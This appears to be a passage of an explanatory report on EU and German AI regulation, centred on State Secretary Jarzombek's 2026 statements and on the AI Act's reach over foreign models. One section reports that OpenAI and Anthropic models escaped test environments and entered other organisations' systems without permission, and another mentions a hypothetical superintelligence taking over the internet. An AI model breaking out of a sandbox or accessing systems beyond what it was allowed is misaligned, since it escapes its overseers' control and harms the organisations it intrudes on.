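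Its work is not wasted, since most of the requirements will return in December 2027 and customers may ask for evidence of compliance before then. But it may have to redo some of that work if the standards differ from what it assumed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, warned at the Luxembourg meeting in June 2025 that even talking about a delay would make companies less willing to apply EU rules. Still, she would not rule out a delay if the standards were not ready.

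The governments asking for more time were partly responsible for the problem. The omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were missing, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Germany was one of the late states, as its own law came into force two days after the omnibus. It could have removed the uncertainty caused by its own lateness without Brussels, though that does not make the argument about missing standards wrong.

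Industry wanted changes to the rules as well as more time. BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a position paper by the main German industry federation, called for longer deadlines, simpler product testing and closer alignment with existing product law. The DIHK considered the wider omnibus package a step in the right direction but said it failed to make digital law less complex. It asked for "safe harbour" rules that would give companies certainty if they acted lawfully. The digital industry association BVDW supported many of the Commission's proposed changes but warned that parts of the proposal created new legal uncertainty and would make investment harder.

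The final law partly justifies that worry. Moving machinery into its own regulation and limiting overlapping duties for other products should eventually save manufacturers work, but both depend on further legal acts by the Commission. Until the Commission adopts them, a maker of medical devices won't know which of its AI duties will be limited, even though it knows when they begin.

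## What does Jarzombek think European AI law can achieve?

Jarzombek thinks European AI law can give companies one set of rules for the whole market. He doubts that it can attract AI developers or stop a dangerous system that emerges in the United States. He made the first point in the Bundestag in June 2026 and voiced the doubts in two radio interviews in September.

The doubts are partly justified. The European Commission can fine an American company that refuses to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot stop the company from developing that model at home. However, the AI Act is a weak explanation for why so few leading developers are in Europe.

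### The Bundestag speech of 12 June 2026

The day after passing the KI-MIG, the Bundestag debated two AfD motions. In one, the AfD demanded cheaper energy, including nuclear power, and an 80% cut in EU bureaucracy. In the other, it proposed a European AI project modelled on Airbus. Jarzombek answered for the government, according to the Bundestag's minutes.

He argued that the state must above all keep out of companies' way, and gave the digital omnibus as an example. He said it had extended deadlines where standards were missing and simplified the rules for machinery, the heart of German industry. He also praised the KI-MIG for adding nothing to EU law and for leaving companies with the authorities they already knew, which avoided the duplicate structures the Länder had warned about.

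He overstated one success when he said that the omnibus's relief for very small companies "now" applied to firms with up to 750 employees. The European Parliament did not vote on the omnibus until four days later, and firms of that size got only part of the relief, such as simplified documentation.

Jarzombek told the Bundestag that regulation was important and not a problem. He said the AI Act and the KI-MIG gave companies a uniform legal framework, while the American states had passed 145 different laws. He also defended rules such as labels for AI-generated content and the ban on apps that produce fake nude images. His comparison with the United States is a fair argument for legal certainty but a weaker one about competitiveness, because American companies lead in AI despite those 145 laws.

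Jarzombek said the state was using AI to speed up permits for railways and bridges, and had brought nine start-ups together with 20 municipalities to improve public services. It was also setting up an AI Safety Institute to assess new models. He said this was not enough, because companies had to adopt AI themselves and the state was not a better entrepreneur than they were.

The AfD's Robin Jünger replied that the government was doing much that was right, but that the KI-MIG was a massive obstacle for small companies. Sonja Lemke of Die Linke called AI in public administration a gigantic risk, because such systems often reproduce human prejudice while appearing neutral, and harm the weakest people most. The Social Democrats and Greens mainly attacked the AfD's motions. Holger Mann, a Social Democrat, agreed with Jarzombek that the AI Act could be a selling point for European products.

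### The warnings before the September interviews

By September, public debate had shifted from competitiveness to danger. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026) reported in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* that the companies had been testing the models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the victims were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

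Leading figures in the AI industry were also calling for stricter rules and slower development, a demand that a researcher discusses in the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*. In June, Mann had already cited such a call by Anthropic. On 14 September the CDU politician Ralph Brinkhaus called for worldwide standards whether or not developers paused, according to the agency report *Politiker fordern weltweite Standards für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

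Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported Jarzombek's interview with the radio station WDR 5 the next day, and the news agency dpa gave a fuller account in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär*. Jarzombek said that Europe had concentrated too much on regulation and also needed to use AI's potential. The EU's very complicated rules had not brought AI developers to Europe, he said. In his view, the United States and China were the players, and because Europe had no comparably powerful models, it was now "something between moderator and playing field".

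Two days later, the Berlin station rbb24 Inforadio asked him about protection from AI. According to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium*, he said there was no single, simple solution. If a superintelligence in the United States took over the whole internet, as some people had warned, "certainly no European law" could change that or hold it back. He added that Wildberger had pushed hard for international monitoring and regulation.

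Jarzombek called regulation important in June but complained in September that there had been too much focus on it. These statements are compatible, since a person can want uniform rules and still think Europe neglected investment. But his complaint about complicated rules came only seven weeks after the omnibus took effect, a law he had presented in June as a great relief for business. The setting probably explains some of the difference. In June he was defending his government's new law against a party that wanted to scrap most EU rules, while in September he was explaining why Europe had so little control over events.

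### Did the AI Act fail to attract developers?

The AI Act's first article lists its aims as a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, protection from harm and support for innovation. Attracting the leading AI developers, who have not moved to Europe, was not its main purpose. Jarzombek still has some basis for judging the Act by that standard, because its preamble also mentions the goal of making the EU a global leader in secure and ethical AI.

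It is hard to blame the Act for Europe's position, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already ahead when it came into force, a year before its duties for general-purpose models began. Companies may have stayed away from Europe because they expected strict rules, but Jarzombek offered no evidence of this.

The Act also gives a developer little reason to prefer California to Berlin. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American developer can avoid them only by giving up European customers. This argument is weaker for European start-ups, which may find it harder to win their first customers in another market.

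Speakers in the June debate gave several other explanations:

- **Capital:** Jünger said that German founders could hardly find money to grow. Mann said that Germany could not suddenly compete with countries that mobilise trillions. Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens put China's planned AI spending at almost $300 billion and America's at half a trillion.
- **Energy:** The AfD blamed expensive electricity and wanted nuclear power back. The Greens and Social Democrats answered that renewable energy was cheaper or a better basis for German AI.
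- **Skilled workers:** Lenhard argued that the AfD's hostility to immigrants kept foreign specialists away.

Each party favoured the explanation that suited its programme, but speakers on both sides of the chamber mentioned capital. Besides the law, Jarzombek blamed large industrial companies, which he said in the WDR interview had failed to invest enough in European data centres. This explains the lack of computing capacity better than the AI Act does, because the Act does not regulate the construction of data centres.

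### Does Europe need powerful models to have influence?

Jarzombek's second claim resembles one the AfD's Ruben Rupp made in June. Rupp said Germany need not bother discussing AI's risks if it could not develop leading models, because the United States and perhaps China would then decide alone. Lenhard disagreed and called the EU the only level of government that could take on the big technology companies. Carolin Wagner, a Social Democrat, said other countries envied and copied Europe's rules.

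Both sides have a point, because they mean different kinds of influence. Europe can affect how companies behave when they want European customers. Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesetz formt Unternehmensregeln weltweit* (2026) describes the AI Act as shaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo. But Europe has much less influence over whether an American or Chinese company trains a more powerful model, which was the subject of the debate Jarzombek was talking about. Others were sceptical too. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had just presented Europe as a driving force in AI, and critics replied that most leading developers were elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026).

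His remedy is to build data centres, which he considers important for European sovereignty, and he wants the private sector to lead. In June he said the government aimed to quadruple Germany's AI capacity by making it easier to connect data centres to the grid and by applying waste heat rules more flexibly, rather than by building the centres itself. In September he called the EU's "gigafactories", its programme for very large AI computing centres, helpful but, like everything the state does, complicated and slow. He wants industry to place orders so that Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz retail group and others have a reason to build.

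This is a sensible account of what holds investors back, since few companies will spend billions on a data centre unless it has customers. Jarzombek could also point to the state, which had awarded a contract for its AI cloud to German companies. But he did not explain why a manufacturer should choose a European provider if an American one is cheaper or better. The AfD's main objection was energy. Rupp said that data centres would need at least 10 gigawatts and that the government's plan to supply it from renewable sources was uneconomic.

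Data centres would also solve only part of the problem Jarzombek described. If a German data centre runs an American model, its operator can keep customers' data in Germany and may be able to keep the service going in a dispute. But the American developer still decides how to train the next version and whether Europeans can use it. To become a "player" in Jarzombek's sense, Europe would need leading models as well as data centres. Europe does have developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mann suggested a joint project with Mistral, and Jarzombek praised Aleph Alpha's cooperation with the Canadian company Cohere. But in September Jarzombek said that Europe had no models as powerful as those in the debate.

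### Can European law reach models from abroad?

The AI Act gives the Commission more power over American companies than Jarzombek's remark suggests. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

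These powers depend on a connection to the European market:

| Situation | What the Commission can do under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An American company sells a model in the EU | Demand information, evaluate the model, request its withdrawal and impose fines |
| A model causes harm during testing, before its release | Disputed |
| A company develops a model in the United States and never offers it in Europe | Very little |
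| Anyone can already download the model | Act against the provider, but not retrieve every copy |

The summer's incidents belong in the second row. The EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered what had happened, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argued that such tests fell under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to act on a danger that appears in the laboratory until the model is on sale.

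The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October. Stanciuc reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month. These steps show that European law can make American developers explain what happens in their tests, but the Commission has not ordered any measure or imposed a fine in these cases, so it is not yet clear whether the law can change how the companies test.

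Jarzombek is therefore right about the case he described. A company that never sells its most powerful system in Europe has little to fear from the Commission, and a ban on sales would not protect Europeans from a system that spreads across the internet. But almost no law would work in a case this extreme. Even an American statute could not hold back a superintelligence that had already taken over the internet. Laws have to change what companies do before they lose control of their systems.

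At that stage, access to the European market gives the EU some leverage. A company that wants to sell a model to around 450 million people may accept stricter safety tests, and may find it easier to apply them to all its models than to keep a separate process for Europe. It may also release the model in Europe later or not at all. This leverage is weakest when a company believes getting ahead of its rivals is worth more than its European revenue.

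### Wildberger's call for international oversight

Because European law cannot control development abroad, Wildberger wants an international authority. On 3 September, he responded to the incidents with AI agents by saying that the risks were real and calling for oversight modelled on nuclear regulation (agency report, *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht*, 2026). Later that month, he again sought closer international cooperation (Deutschlandfunk, *Wildberger regt internationale Regulierung an*, 2026). The proposal is Wildberger's, though Jarzombek mentioned these efforts approvingly on rbb.

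The nuclear comparison shows how a country can help control the most dangerous technology without having it. Germany has no nuclear weapons but belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and takes part in its decisions. However, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them voluntarily and only at selected civilian sites. An AI authority with the same exception would have the least power over the countries with the most powerful models.

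In September, 22 heads of state and government also pressed for tighter international supervision of especially powerful AI, though critics warned that their plan was a sham solution (Reich, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, 2026). The German government supported common safety standards and was expanding its own ability to assess advanced models (Bundestag, *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken*, 2026). With that expertise, Germany could check developers' safety claims for itself under any international agreement.

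Growth was the more prominent theme in November. At the opening of its annual technology conference, the Digital Summit, the government wanted German businesses to adopt AI much faster, as Gerke reported in *Weniger reden, mehr machen*. Wildberger said on 19 November that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026). He told dpa that growth rates beyond 4% or 5% were realistic with more AI, and the CDU repeated this forecast on its website on 1 December in Kerl's *Bundesregierung fördert KI* (2026). These statements match Jarzombek's wish for more investment, but they come from Wildberger and the government and do not show whether Jarzombek has changed his mind about European law since September.
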